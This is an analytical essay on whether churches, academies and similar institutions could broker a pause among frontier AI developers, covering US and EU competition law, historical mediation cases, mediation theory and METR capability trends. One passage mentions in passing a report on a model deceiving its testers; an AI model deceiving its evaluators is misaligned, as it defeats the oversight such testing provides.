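Some of the chronology supports that reading. In January, four months before the encyclical, Hassabis said he would favour a pause if everyone joined. Both reasons Amodei gave in September were technical. Axios listed AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres as the groups that had campaigned for a slowdown before the developers did. Of these, only the academics resemble the institutions discussed here.

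The other reading is that moral institutions helped make slowing down respectable. An executive who calls for a slowdown has to persuade investors and colleagues that the call is neither hysteria nor a trick. By the end of July 2026, the Pope had asked for a slowdown, and so had an assembly of Nobel laureates that staff from three developers attended. The Pope owned no shares in Anthropic, so the charge of regulatory capture did not apply to him. Christopher Olah, who spoke at the launch of the encyclical in May, signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July.

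The dates fit this reading too, but they don't prove it. Anthropic published its conditions for a pause ten days after the launch of the encyclical. The employees' statement came out twelve days after the assembly at Castel Gandolfo, but also seven days after OpenAI's disclosure. Olah may equally have given the Pope some technical credibility, rather than gained moral credibility from him.

The evidence better supports the view that the Vatican and the laureates were bystanders in bringing the companies together, because other organisers are known to have done it. It is unclear whether the Vatican and the laureates made the idea of a slowdown more acceptable. If they did, they did not make it more acceptable to Trump and Sacks, whose support the signatories most needed.

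Several kinds of evidence could separate the two readings:

- Dated drafts of *Pacing the Frontier*. If its central request was already there before 14 July, it did not come from Castel Gandolfo. If the request first appeared afterwards, and people who had attended helped to write it, the assembly was probably a source.
- Messages inside the companies. Executives who used the Pope or the laureates to persuade a board or nervous investors would have left some trace of it.
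- Signatures by team. People who accept an invitation to an assembly on AI and nuclear war are probably worried already, so their own signatures reveal little. It would mean more if their immediate colleagues signed at a clearly higher rate than similar teams elsewhere in the same company.
- Repeated polls. The 55% of September is a single figure and cannot show a change. If support for a slowdown rose between the encyclical's launch on 25 May and OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, and rose more among Catholics than among other Americans, the Pope probably persuaded some of them. If it rose only after 21 July, and by the same amount in both groups, the Hugging Face breach is the better explanation.

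## Whether competition law permits a brokered slowdown

A broker that persuaded American AI developers to accept a pause could expose them, and itself, to lawsuits. A pause is an agreement between rival companies to produce less. Such agreements usually break the law, even if the companies mean well, whereas rival governments can legally sign a treaty to limit their weapons.

The first such lawsuit came on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. Four paying chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions worth less. The complaint relies on public statements and press reports and includes no leaked emails, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown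 pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

The case may well fail. The executives did not say how much they would slow down or when, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs need more than evidence of competitors behaving alike. But the companies now have to defend themselves over an essay and some social media posts, and a signed agreement to pause would give plaintiffs much stronger evidence.

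### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law passed in 1890, prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a developer that slows down entirely on its own does not violate it.

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, as illegal per se, which means the companies lose once a plaintiff proves the agreement exists, whatever their reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A court would probably apply the rule of reason if two developers designed a safety test together, but it might well treat an agreement that neither would release a new model before June as illegal per se.

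Felstead (2025) notes two exceptions in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Courts may apply the rule of reason to a limit on output if they have little experience with that type of arrangement, or if the product could not exist without cooperation. A sports league, for example, needs agreed rules before it can sell any matches. Developers could argue that courts have little experience with AI pauses, but it would be harder to argue that their models could not exist without cooperation, since they already sell them without pausing.

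Even under the rule of reason, safety is an uncertain defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics barred members from competing on price for a job. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers could not defend their rule by arguing that competition was harmful in their field.

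Developers who said competition was making AI too dangerous would be making much the same argument. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. A court might accept that reply, but a company's lawyers could not promise it would.

Misjudging whether a slowdown is legal could be expensive. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and customers can all sue, and private plaintiffs who win collect three times their loss. If a court found that a six-month pause had cost 10 million subscribers $2 a month each, the loss would be $120 million and the award $360 million. The plaintiffs could collect the full award from any one of the conspirators, including a broker that had joined the conspiracy.

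### Three ways to arrange a pause

The scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 is narrower than a general pause. It works in five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing or releasing similar ones.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop similar work too.
4. Researchers study the dangerous ability and put safeguards in place.
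5. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

The scheme therefore specifies the trigger and the end point that Anthropic's essay left open. The scheme's legal risk depends on what the developers promise and to whom.

In the loosest version, developers promise nothing and pause only because of public pressure. Felstead sees little legal risk in this, because there is no agreement. Churches and academies could supply some of the pressure, but a developer that paused would have no assurance that its rivals would too.

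In another version, the developers sign a contract with one another, agreeing to hire a third party to run the tests, to tell one another when a model fails, and to pause. Felstead considers the risk considerable because a court could treat the contract as a plain limit on output and condemn it per se.

In the shared-auditor version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, promising to pause if its own model fails a test or if the auditor reports that a rival's model has failed. Felstead finds this "more defensible", especially if the auditor is independent and the tests leave the auditor no discretion. But one developer's failed test would still reduce another developer's output, so the separate contracts might work like a single agreement among the developers.

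Felstead describes a "quagmire" in which the features that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, notices to rivals, verification and penalties, are also evidence of an illegal agreement. The problem is worst in an assurance game, because the promise that would reassure each developer, to stop if the others stop, is itself an agreement in the legal sense.

### Putting a church or an academy in the middle

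Companies cannot escape the Sherman Act by communicating only through a middleman. Lawyers call a conspiracy organized this way "hub-and-spoke". The middleman is the hub, its separate dealings with each company are the spokes, and an understanding among the companies themselves is the rim, without which there are only separate contracts. Plaintiffs often prove the rim by showing that each company went along because it expected the others to.

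Toys "R" Us was the hub in a 1990s case. It wanted toy makers to stop selling their most popular toys to warehouse clubs. No maker wanted to give up those sales while its competitors kept them, so the retailer assured each one that the others were going along. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the toy makers had conspired. A broker would likewise try to assure each AI developer that the others would slow down.

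The toy makers aimed to protect a retailer from cheaper competitors, and a judge would surely have more sympathy for a pope trying to prevent a catastrophe. But the method would be similar. If a papal diplomat privately sounded out several executives and told them that their answers matched, a plaintiff could call the diplomat the hub and the matching answers the rim.

A public appeal can also create legal risk. In a 1939 Supreme Court case, a cinema operator had demanded minimum ticket prices in a letter to eight film distributors that named all eight as recipients. The Court held that the distributors had conspired, because each had complied knowing that the others had received the same invitation. A church that wrote to six developers asking them all to pause on the same date would create a similar risk. A joint ceremony would help the developers trust one another, but it would also give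 a plaintiff evidence that they had agreed.

American officials have recently treated coordination through a third party as possible collusion. *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that the Justice Department filed a statement in a lawsuit over frozen potatoes, arguing that companies may be acting together if each shares information and expects the others to do so, even when a third party handles the exchange. In January 2026 FTC chair Andrew Ferguson wrote to 42 law firms about their part in an outside diversity programme, which he called "potentially anticompetitive collusion". The programme's ethical purpose did not protect the firms from suspicion, although the letter was a warning rather than a court ruling and was probably motivated partly by the administration's dislike of such programmes.

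The National Society of Professional Engineers lost its antitrust case in 1978 even though it was enforcing a code of ethics. A good cause can sometimes win a fuller hearing. In 1993 an appeals court declined to condemn a student aid agreement between MIT and the Ivy League universities outright, and ordered a full rule-of-reason analysis. But those universities were charities, and most frontier developers work for profit.

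American courts treat the Holy See as a foreign state, so it is hard to sue. An academy lacks this protection, and the Holy See's status would not help the developers.

Leon Sullivan's code for companies in South Africa looks safer, partly because each company made its promise to him and partly because commitments such as desegregating a canteen do not limit output. A developer could likewise promise the Vatican, with little legal risk, that it would admit outside evaluators. Promising to delay its next model if its competitors delayed theirs would be far riskier, even if it made that promise only to the Vatican.

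### What rivals can do together more safely

Since 1961 the Supreme Court has held that competitors may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition. *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement by developers' employees, was such a request. The subscribers who sued in September do not object to such requests, or to the companies asking for an exemption. A church could therefore bring executives together to draft a petition for a compulsory pause, but it would have to keep them from agreeing to pause before the law required it.

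An academy could also publish a standard and let each developer decide whether to adopt it. American law gives organisations that develop standards some protection. Courts judge their work under the rule of reason, and an organisation that notifies the authorities owes only actual damages if found liable. But this protection does not cover the companies that take part, and a standard specifying when they should all stop training could still look like a limit on output.

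Even a prestigious standards body can be liable under antitrust law if it lets a company misuse its rules. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable after members of a society committee, one of whom worked for a manufacturer, used its boiler code to suggest that a competitor's device was unsafe. An academy that set standards for AI models would need to keep the developers' employees from deciding which models meet them.

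Exchanging safety findings carries even less legal risk. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models, and *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have avoided unreleased ones for fear of regulators. A report on how a model deceived its testers helps other developers without revealing what its maker plans to sell. Release dates and prices are much more sensitive. Verifying a pause would also involve sensitive information. Even if an auditor published only whether each company had complied, rivals could use that to coordinate.

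### Guidance, waivers and a legal duty

In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which developers could have consulted until the agencies withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines included "safety zones" for partners with a combined market share of no more than 20%, and for joint research if at least three comparable, independent efforts remained outside it. These safety zones would not have helped with a pause, because a pause that left three comparable developers at work would achieve little.

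On 23 February 2026 the two agencies asked for comments on new guidelines. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, wanted them to presume that genuine AI joint ventures are good for competition if they are limited to work such as research and testing. Felstead would go further and have the agencies explain when a pause would qualify for the rule of reason.

Competition lawyers seem to prefer guidance to an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the experts on a panel it consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that the agencies are still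 allowed to weigh safety against competition after *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

Developers and a prospective auditor could ask for such a letter before anyone signed a contract. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the department's antitrust division, said in April that he was open to "creative solutions", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). But a letter would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Informal encouragement from the White House would not protect developers either. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that officials' tacit approval of a scheme by oil companies did not give the companies immunity.

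Only Congress can provide full protection. It could change the law on joint research to allow pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger, as Felstead proposes. Or it could copy a 2015 law that let companies share information about cyberattacks. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill on that model, covering "information or assistance" about the risks of frontier models. The bill seems broad enough to protect a broker who passes on a warning, but it does not clearly cover an agreement to stop work. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. According to the subscribers' complaint, Congress had enacted no exemption by 18 September.

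Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and thought it would help if officials mediated them. AI companies have also sought permission to slow down together, a much broader request, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat-digging" means building defences against competitors. Ferguson doubted that the companies were sincere in asking for regulation and exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse.

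Huamani and Chan report that Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules under a waiver. Gomez has a commercial interest in this objection, but it is a good one, because companies that may legally discuss how fast to develop AI can also discuss how to keep newcomers out. A broker could partly address this by inviting smaller developers and publishing a record of the talks. Congress could make both steps conditions of any exemption, which should also cover the broker.

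Altman thought OpenAI could begin without an exemption, and he was right about steps a company takes alone, such as admitting evaluators. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over waivers suggests. Altman's position is harder to defend for a mutual speed limit, and the complaint already cites his decision not to wait as evidence of intent.

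The fourth version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme avoids the problem. If a law required every developer to stop when a model failed certain tests, a company that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. The law would also impose penalties, which a moral institution cannot do. But it would bind only developers within its reach, and Felstead sees no sign that such a law is coming.

### European law

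The European Union's main rule on agreements between competitors, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, expressly mentions agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A joint pause on training would fit that description closely. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for an agreement with Daimler that involved no price fixing. The three carmakers had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, although they knew how to build the technology to do so.

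Unlike that agreement, which made cars dirtier, a pause would be meant to make AI safer, and Article 101 allows companies to defend an agreement by its benefits. They must show that it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the gain, that every restriction is necessary, and that substantial competition remains. A pause among all the leading developers would have particular trouble meeting the last condition. The EU also has a special exemption for joint research, but the regulation behind it, which Felstead quotes, lists "a quicker launch" of products among the benefits, and a pause would delay launches.

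European law can punish the middleman as well. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consulting firm, organised meetings for makers of plastic additives who were fixing prices, and tried to settle their disputes. It did not make or sell additives, but the Commission fined it €348,000, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2015. The rule applies to bodies engaged in economic activity, so a church that charged nothing might escape it, but a paid auditor probably would not. The developers could be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover, and an exemption from the US Congress would not protect them in Europe.

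## What the cases share, where they differ and which role fits AI

Moral institutions have intervened between many kinds of rivals, from armies to makers of baby milk. Times in the table below run from the institution's first step to the result, unless the cell gives another end point.

| Rivals | Did they want a deal? | Institution's job | Who verified | Who could enforce | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
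| Argentina and Chile, 1978–84 | They wanted to avoid war, but accepted no common terms until 1984 | Vatican: good offices, then mediation | Each watched the other's army | Nobody, though other states warned Argentina | 6 years | War averted, treaty signed |
| United States and Cuba, 2014 | Yes | Vatican: encouragement and hosting | Nobody | Nobody | Under a year | Relations restored, partly reversed later |
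| Russia and Ukraine, since 2025 | No | Vatican: offer to host | Nobody | Nobody | 19 months so far | No talks at the Vatican |
| United States and Soviet Union, missile defences | Not at first | Pugwash: hosting | Each side's satellites | Each side, by leaving the treaty | 8 years | Treaty, with Pugwash's share in dispute |
| United States and North Vietnam, 1967 | Not on the terms offered | Pugwash members: messengers | Nobody | Nobody | 4 months | Offer rejected |
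| United States and Soviet Union, nuclear tests, 1985–87 | Only the Soviet side | Soviet Academy and an American environmental group: verification | Their scientists | Nobody | 9 months to the first station | Stations worked, Soviet tests resumed |
| United States and Soviet Union, Cuba, 1962 | Yes | Red Cross: inspector | American ships and planes | American navy | 16 days | Red Cross never inspected a ship |
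| Armies, blinding lasers | Mostly, by 1995 | Red Cross: expert meetings and advocacy | Nobody | Nobody | 6 years | Ban has held |
| Armies, autonomous weapons | Many did, but not Russia or the United States | Red Cross: advocacy | Nobody | Nobody | 5 years so far | No mandate to negotiate a binding treaty |
| Biologists, recombinant DNA | Yes | US academy: call for a halt | Colleagues, through publication | Research funders, from 1976 | 7 months | Halt held until new rules replaced it |
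| Laboratories, edited embryos | Most did | Academies: standard | Nobody | National courts and regulators | 3 years to the first known breach | Mostly kept |
| American companies in South Africa | Only under pressure | Leon Sullivan: code of conduct | Consulting firm | Investors | 14 months to the first signatures | Modest gains, then Sullivan gave up on the code |
| Makers of infant formula | Only under pressure | Churches: boycott and talks | Campaigners and Nestlé's own commission | Customers | 7 years | Nestlé gave way, but a new boycott followed |
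| AI developers, since 2016 | Some leaders, if everyone joined | Vatican: hosting and advocacy | Nobody | Nobody | 10 years so far | No known limit accepted |

### Testing the patterns on the failures

These cases are a biased sample. People write books about a pope who stops a war but rarely record a bishop's unanswered letter to a general. Suppose moral institutions intervened 20 times and succeeded four times. A historian who knew of every success but only a quarter of the failures would count four successes in eight attempts, a rate of 50% instead of 20%.

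Statistics on ordinary mediation have a related problem. A study of civil wars found that governments and rebels were 39% more likely to reach a bargain with a mediator than without one. But rivals who already want a deal are more likely to invite a mediator, so mediation may not explain the whole difference.

The failures are therefore a better test of what matters. Vietnam and Ukraine fit the most obvious pattern, that brokers succeed when the rivals want a deal. But a broker must also offer something the rivals can't get faster elsewhere. In 1962 both superpowers wanted a deal and accepted the Red Cross, yet the American navy did the work instead.

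Verification matters less consistently. The ban on blinding lasers has held although nobody inspects armies for them, and the Soviet Union resumed testing even though the seismic stations in Kazakhstan worked well. Inspection is most useful when rivals want to keep an agreement but cheating is tempting and easy to hide. An AI pause fits that description better than most of these cases do.

Legal authority was not enough either, as Argentina's rejection of the British award showed.

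How much the parties had to give up explains more of the results. Biologists gave up two types of experiment for a few months, and armies gave up a laser they hardly wanted. Armies kept using poison gas in the First World War because they thought it might matter in battle, and Russia refuses to give up autonomous weapons for the same reason. Both superpowers had once wanted missile defences, but by 1972, when they agreed to limit them, they had come to doubt that the systems were worth the money. AI developers still believe that stronger models are worth the money.

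### Why rivals may not believe a peacemaker

A broker without force depends on being believed. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) compares two warnings. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's president, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falklands. Galtieri answered, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In 1999 a Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, told Serbia to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously, and Serbia accepted NATO's terms.

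Haig was telling the truth, but he sympathised with Britain and would have said the same thing if he had been bluffing. Russia was on Serbia's side, so Serbia had reason to believe its warning. (Another scholar doubts that the threat of invasion was important.)

Kydd then shows that a mediator who favours neither side can have Haig's problem too. In the model, one party must decide how much to concede to a rival who may be willing to fight. The mediator has some evidence about the rival and can pass it on. A warning that the rival will fight leads to a bigger concession, which makes conflict less likely. A mediator who only wants peace will therefore give the warning whatever the evidence shows, and the party ignores the warning because it knows this.

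The article's illustrative values show how strong the temptation to lie is. Suppose the mediator's evidence suggests that the rival probably won't fight. If the mediator says so, the party offers half of the disputed prize, and the chance of conflict is 20%. If the mediator lies and the party believes it, the party offers about 58%, and the chance of conflict falls to about 3%. A mediator who dislikes conflict as much as the party does will tell the truth only if it also cares at least 78% as much as the party does about the party's share of the prize.

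Pope Leo's preference for restraint is publicly known. Wysocki (2026) notes in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* that the pope was talking about a pause long before September's uproar. If a papal diplomat warned OpenAI that Anthropic would walk out unless OpenAI accepted a stricter limit, OpenAI could reasonably suspect that the Vatican would say so whether or not it was true.

Pugwash supports the argument. Soviet experts who had heard the American case against missile defences at its meetings could make that case at home as loyal citizens, which no American official could do. The Beagle mediation is a weaker test. Argentina learned that Chile was willing to fight when Chile mobilised its army. Samorè drafted terms and gave the junta a respectable way to retreat, but the model includes neither role.

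### When a broker can build trust

In an assurance game, each developer instead needs to know whether the others will keep their word. Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, finds that a mediator who only wants cooperation will not be believed in this case either, and that bias towards one side is also harmful.

*The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005), an earlier version of the article, explains that if the parties will meet only once, the mediator must instead prefer no cooperation to one side cooperating and the other exploiting it. For AI, this means a broker who would rather see every company keep racing than see one tricked into pausing alone. A broker who counts any company's pause as progress will vouch for every company, whether or not it can be trusted.

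In the assurance game at the start, developer A pauses if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that B will pause. Suppose A puts the chance at 40%, and the broker's private judgement of B is right 80% of the time. If A knows that the broker reports honestly, a favourable report raises A's estimate to about 73%, and A pauses. If A knows that the broker vouches for everyone, a favourable report leaves the estimate at 40%, and A races.

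A pope who believes that AI endangers humanity may find it hard to advise a willing company not to pause. But Kydd finds that a mediator's wish to keep a reputation for honesty can offset limited bias. The 2005 version cites private judges at medieval fairs, who kept records of merchants accused of wrongdoing. A trader could consult a judge before dealing with a stranger. The Red Cross had a reputation for honesty in 1962, and the Holy See and the older academies also expect to need theirs for a long time. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, add that mediators from democracies have more to lose by lying, because their press is more likely to find out. This would help an American or British academy more than a Chinese one.

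### How a mediator can match an arbitrator

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) is more encouraging for brokers. It compares an arbitrator who can enforce a decision with a mediator who can only recommend one, and proves that under certain conditions both prevent conflict equally often. The mediator must hear from each side privately, keep what it learns confidential, and be prepared to break off the talks.

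Suppose two rivals dispute a prize worth 1, and fighting would destroy a fifth of it. Each is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only it knows which. Rivals of equal strength that fight get 0.4 each. A strong rival that fights a weak one gets 0.64, so it will not accept an equal split if it knows its opponent is weak.

The mediator privately asks each rival how strong it is. If both say they are weak, the mediator proposes an equal split. If only one claims to be strong, it proposes a 0.64 share for that side about 69% of the time and an equal split the rest of the time. If both claim to be strong, it proposes an equal split three times out of seven and otherwise gives up, which leads to a fight. A strong rival offered an equal split can't tell whether its opponent is weak or strong, and on average it would gain nothing by fighting. A weak rival has no reason to exaggerate, because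 that would risk a fight with a strong opponent.

The chance of conflict is one in seven, or about 14%, the lowest any arbitrator could achieve. It is about 21% if the rivals reveal their strength directly to each other.

The gain may be smaller in practice. In *Mediating conflict in the lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2021), people in an experiment bargained over a resource. They were more honest with a mediator than with each other, but they did not settle more often, even when the mediator was a computer running the best possible strategy. Small departures from complete honesty caused much more conflict.

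In the Beagle dispute, the Vatican met several of the conditions. Samorè kept the delegations apart and their concessions confidential, and in 1984 Casaroli warned that a refusal would end the mediation. The warning may have helped, but Argentina's new government probably mattered more. The British award does not test the comparison, because the arbitrator in the theory can enforce its decision and the Crown could not enforce the award.

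For AI developers, the private information could be how capable their unreleased models are. A trusted mediator could learn this from each company and propose limits without revealing who was behind. But the theory doesn't cover what happens after the rivals accept a proposal, and a company could accept a pause and then secretly break it. A mediator who thinks AI might kill everyone would also struggle to credibly threaten to give up.

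### Counting in doublings

METR measures AI progress partly by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model can complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models. The exact horizons are uncertain, but ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

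At that rate, the amount of work AI models can manage would double about twice in the seven months between the Berg letter and the Asilomar conference. If models could manage 27 hours of work at the start, their successors could manage roughly 100 by the end. There would be two and a half doublings in the nine months from the Soviet offer in Copenhagen to the first seismic station, about 20 in the six years of the Beagle dispute, and about 27 in the eight years from the Pugwash paper on missile defences to the treaty.

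Twenty doublings would multiply the time horizon by about a million. The trend may well change long before then, but a limit drafted at the start of such talks would be useless by the end.

The faster cases had narrow aims, and the people who had to act were already willing. The slower ones had to wait for somebody to change their mind or lose power. The Beagle talks took six years, but Samorè needed only two weeks to get a promise not to use force, and that promise made the long talks tolerable. The equivalent promise in AI would be to hold back while the talks continue, but restraint is most of what those talks would be about.

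A broker could start smaller, by asking the developers to promise not to begin fully automated self-improvement before their next meeting, three months away. They could then decide whether to renew the promise. The Berg letter worked in much the same way.

### Host and messenger

The Vatican is well placed to host American developers. It has already hosted staff from three of them, and in July it told an AI summit that it was open to dialogue, according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See is open to dialogue on AI, papal message emphasizes*. Brian Green, an ethicist who has advised the Vatican, has also visited Anthropic's offices, first in December 2025, according to Update Me's *Dios e IA*.

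A host with firm beliefs can drive away the developers it invites. The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026) reports that Christopher Olah considered withdrawing after reading the Pope's position on AI. Hale (2026), citing The New York Times in the newsletter article *NYT*, writes that they disagreed over machine consciousness. That question has little to do with a pause, but the Vatican nearly lost the only developer on its platform over it.

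The Vatican's biggest weakness as a host is that China would probably stay away. The scientists' dialogues and the Brookings–Tsinghua group are better at bringing in Chinese experts, especially when they meet in a neutral country, though they need more people who can speak for American developers. Any host would also need a competition lawyer at the meetings. A host has a good chance of getting rivals to meet, but the Vatican has been meeting technology companies for ten years without getting them to agree to a limit.

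Carrying messages between companies is legally riskier, because a go-between can become the hub of an illegal agreement. Papal diplomats have the discretion for this work but would need technical help. The two Frenchmen who carried messages to Hanoi were useful partly because they saw that one use of the word "if" would cause offence. A messenger who doesn't know how companies measure a training run could miss a similar problem in a proposed limit.

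Carrying messages between Washington and Beijing avoids the competition-law problem, since governments may lawfully agree to slow their companies down. But the Holy See has no diplomatic relations with Beijing, so members of the existing unofficial dialogues would make better messengers. Their chances of success depend on whether each government wants to hear the other's reply.

### Author of a standard

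Academies are the strongest candidates for writing a standard. They could define what counts as a paused training run, which test results should trigger a pause, and what would end it. American, British and Chinese academies held a joint summit on gene editing in 2015, so a text acceptable in both the United States and China is conceivable. But academies lack access to unreleased models, and they would need to revise the standard every few months.

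Academies also have competition from a proposed industry body. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before deployment. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, which proposed an American-led version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. An industry body would have more engineers and better access than an academy, but smaller companies might distrust it, and China is unlikely to accept rules from an organisation led by Americans.

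Sullivan's code became influential because universities and pension funds used it to decide which shares to hold. Alex Friedman, a co-founder of Novata, proposes something similar for AI in the Irish Examiner article *The Pope has moral power but won't set the global agenda*. Sovereign wealth funds, public pension systems and large endowments together manage more than $75 trillion. Under his proposal, a founding group of these investors would make their capital conditional on oversight standards, and a neutral non-profit would collect and compare data on the risks.

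This could help enforce an academy's standard, which the academy can't enforce itself. Friedman says the plan carries no antitrust risk because it relies on disclosure and benchmarking. That is plausible for pooled data, but a joint refusal to fund any company that keeps training would be much harder to defend. The investors also profit from the race, so they are more likely to enforce a rule on audits than to enforce a pause.

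### Verifier and arbitrator

A moral institution would be a poor choice to do the technical checking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A church or the Red Cross would start with no methods at all. The job needs people like the engineers Perrigo (2026) describes in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, who are working on technology that could make a slowdown possible.

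Skilled evaluators can still lack permission to publish what they find. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a fair reason, but the redactions leave those developers to take METR's word about their rival.

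An academy could help by appointing a small panel to read the full evidence in confidence and say publicly whether it supports the evaluator's conclusions. For a pause that included China, the Chinese and American academies could send joint teams, as American and Soviet scientists did in Kazakhstan. Both governments and the companies would have to let them in, and that permission could end as quickly as it did in 1987.

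The White House's auditors will arrive sooner. The companies have until 31 January to put minimum standards for their technical controls in place, but Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The supply of evaluators may grow, since Olson reports that people with ties to Washington told Axios they were thinking of starting their own firms. Such firms might satisfy the administration, but Beijing would have little reason to trust them.

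Arbitration is the role that least suits a moral institution. An arbitrator who ruled that a company must stop training would need engineers to establish the facts, legal authority to give the order, and someone to enforce it. Argentina rejected an award from five international judges, and a developer could probably reject a bishop's ruling more easily. OpenAI has called for an international organisation to coordinate leading AI efforts, according to the National Catholic Register. Such an organisation would be a more convincing arbitrator if governments gave it powers.

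UNICEF did this on a smaller scale when it explained the infant formula code to Nestlé and the boycotters. A panel from several academies could likewise say whether a training run had crossed an agreed limit. Governments would then decide the consequences, or contracts would specify them. The panel would need protection from competition law, and Chinese members if Chinese companies took part.

### Whom these institutions represent

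One objection is that none of these bodies represents all of humanity or has asked the public for permission to negotiate the future of AI. About one person in six is Catholic, academies choose their own members, and only Swiss citizens can sit on the committee that governs the Red Cross.

How much it matters that an institution is unelected depends on its role. The superpowers accepted Swiss inspectors in 1962 because they expected them to be honest, and it did not matter that nobody had elected them. A messenger likewise needs the trust of both sides. Being unelected matters much more when an institution writes the terms, because how much danger to accept for the benefits of AI is a political choice. Scientists can estimate the danger, and a pope can argue about what people owe one another, but neither can consent to the risk on everyone's behalf.

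Inviting more religions and poorer countries would help, and experts told the National Catholic Register that a papal effort would almost certainly try to include places often left out. But a larger meeting is slower and harder to keep confidential, which would weaken the broker as a mediator. It would be better for a small group to negotiate a short, reversible halt and leave lasting rules to legislatures.

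### Talks as cover for racing

Another objection is that companies will attend talks to look responsible while they build the next model. Milder forms of this happened with the Sullivan ratings in South Africa and with the Rome Call. During six months of talks, the time horizon would also double more than one and a half times, roughly tripling.

The objection holds for talks that require nothing of developers. But meetings do harm only if they replace something stronger, and most developers currently face no serious threat of a law that would make them pause. Keeping rivals apart would not slow them down either.

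A broker can make the meetings less useful as cover by asking for a checkable promise at the start, setting a date to review it, and publishing which companies kept it. It must also be prepared to end the talks and say why. Casaroli threatened to end the Beagle mediation, but only after more than five years. An AI broker would need to be ready to do so within months, even if this meant admitting that its effort had failed.
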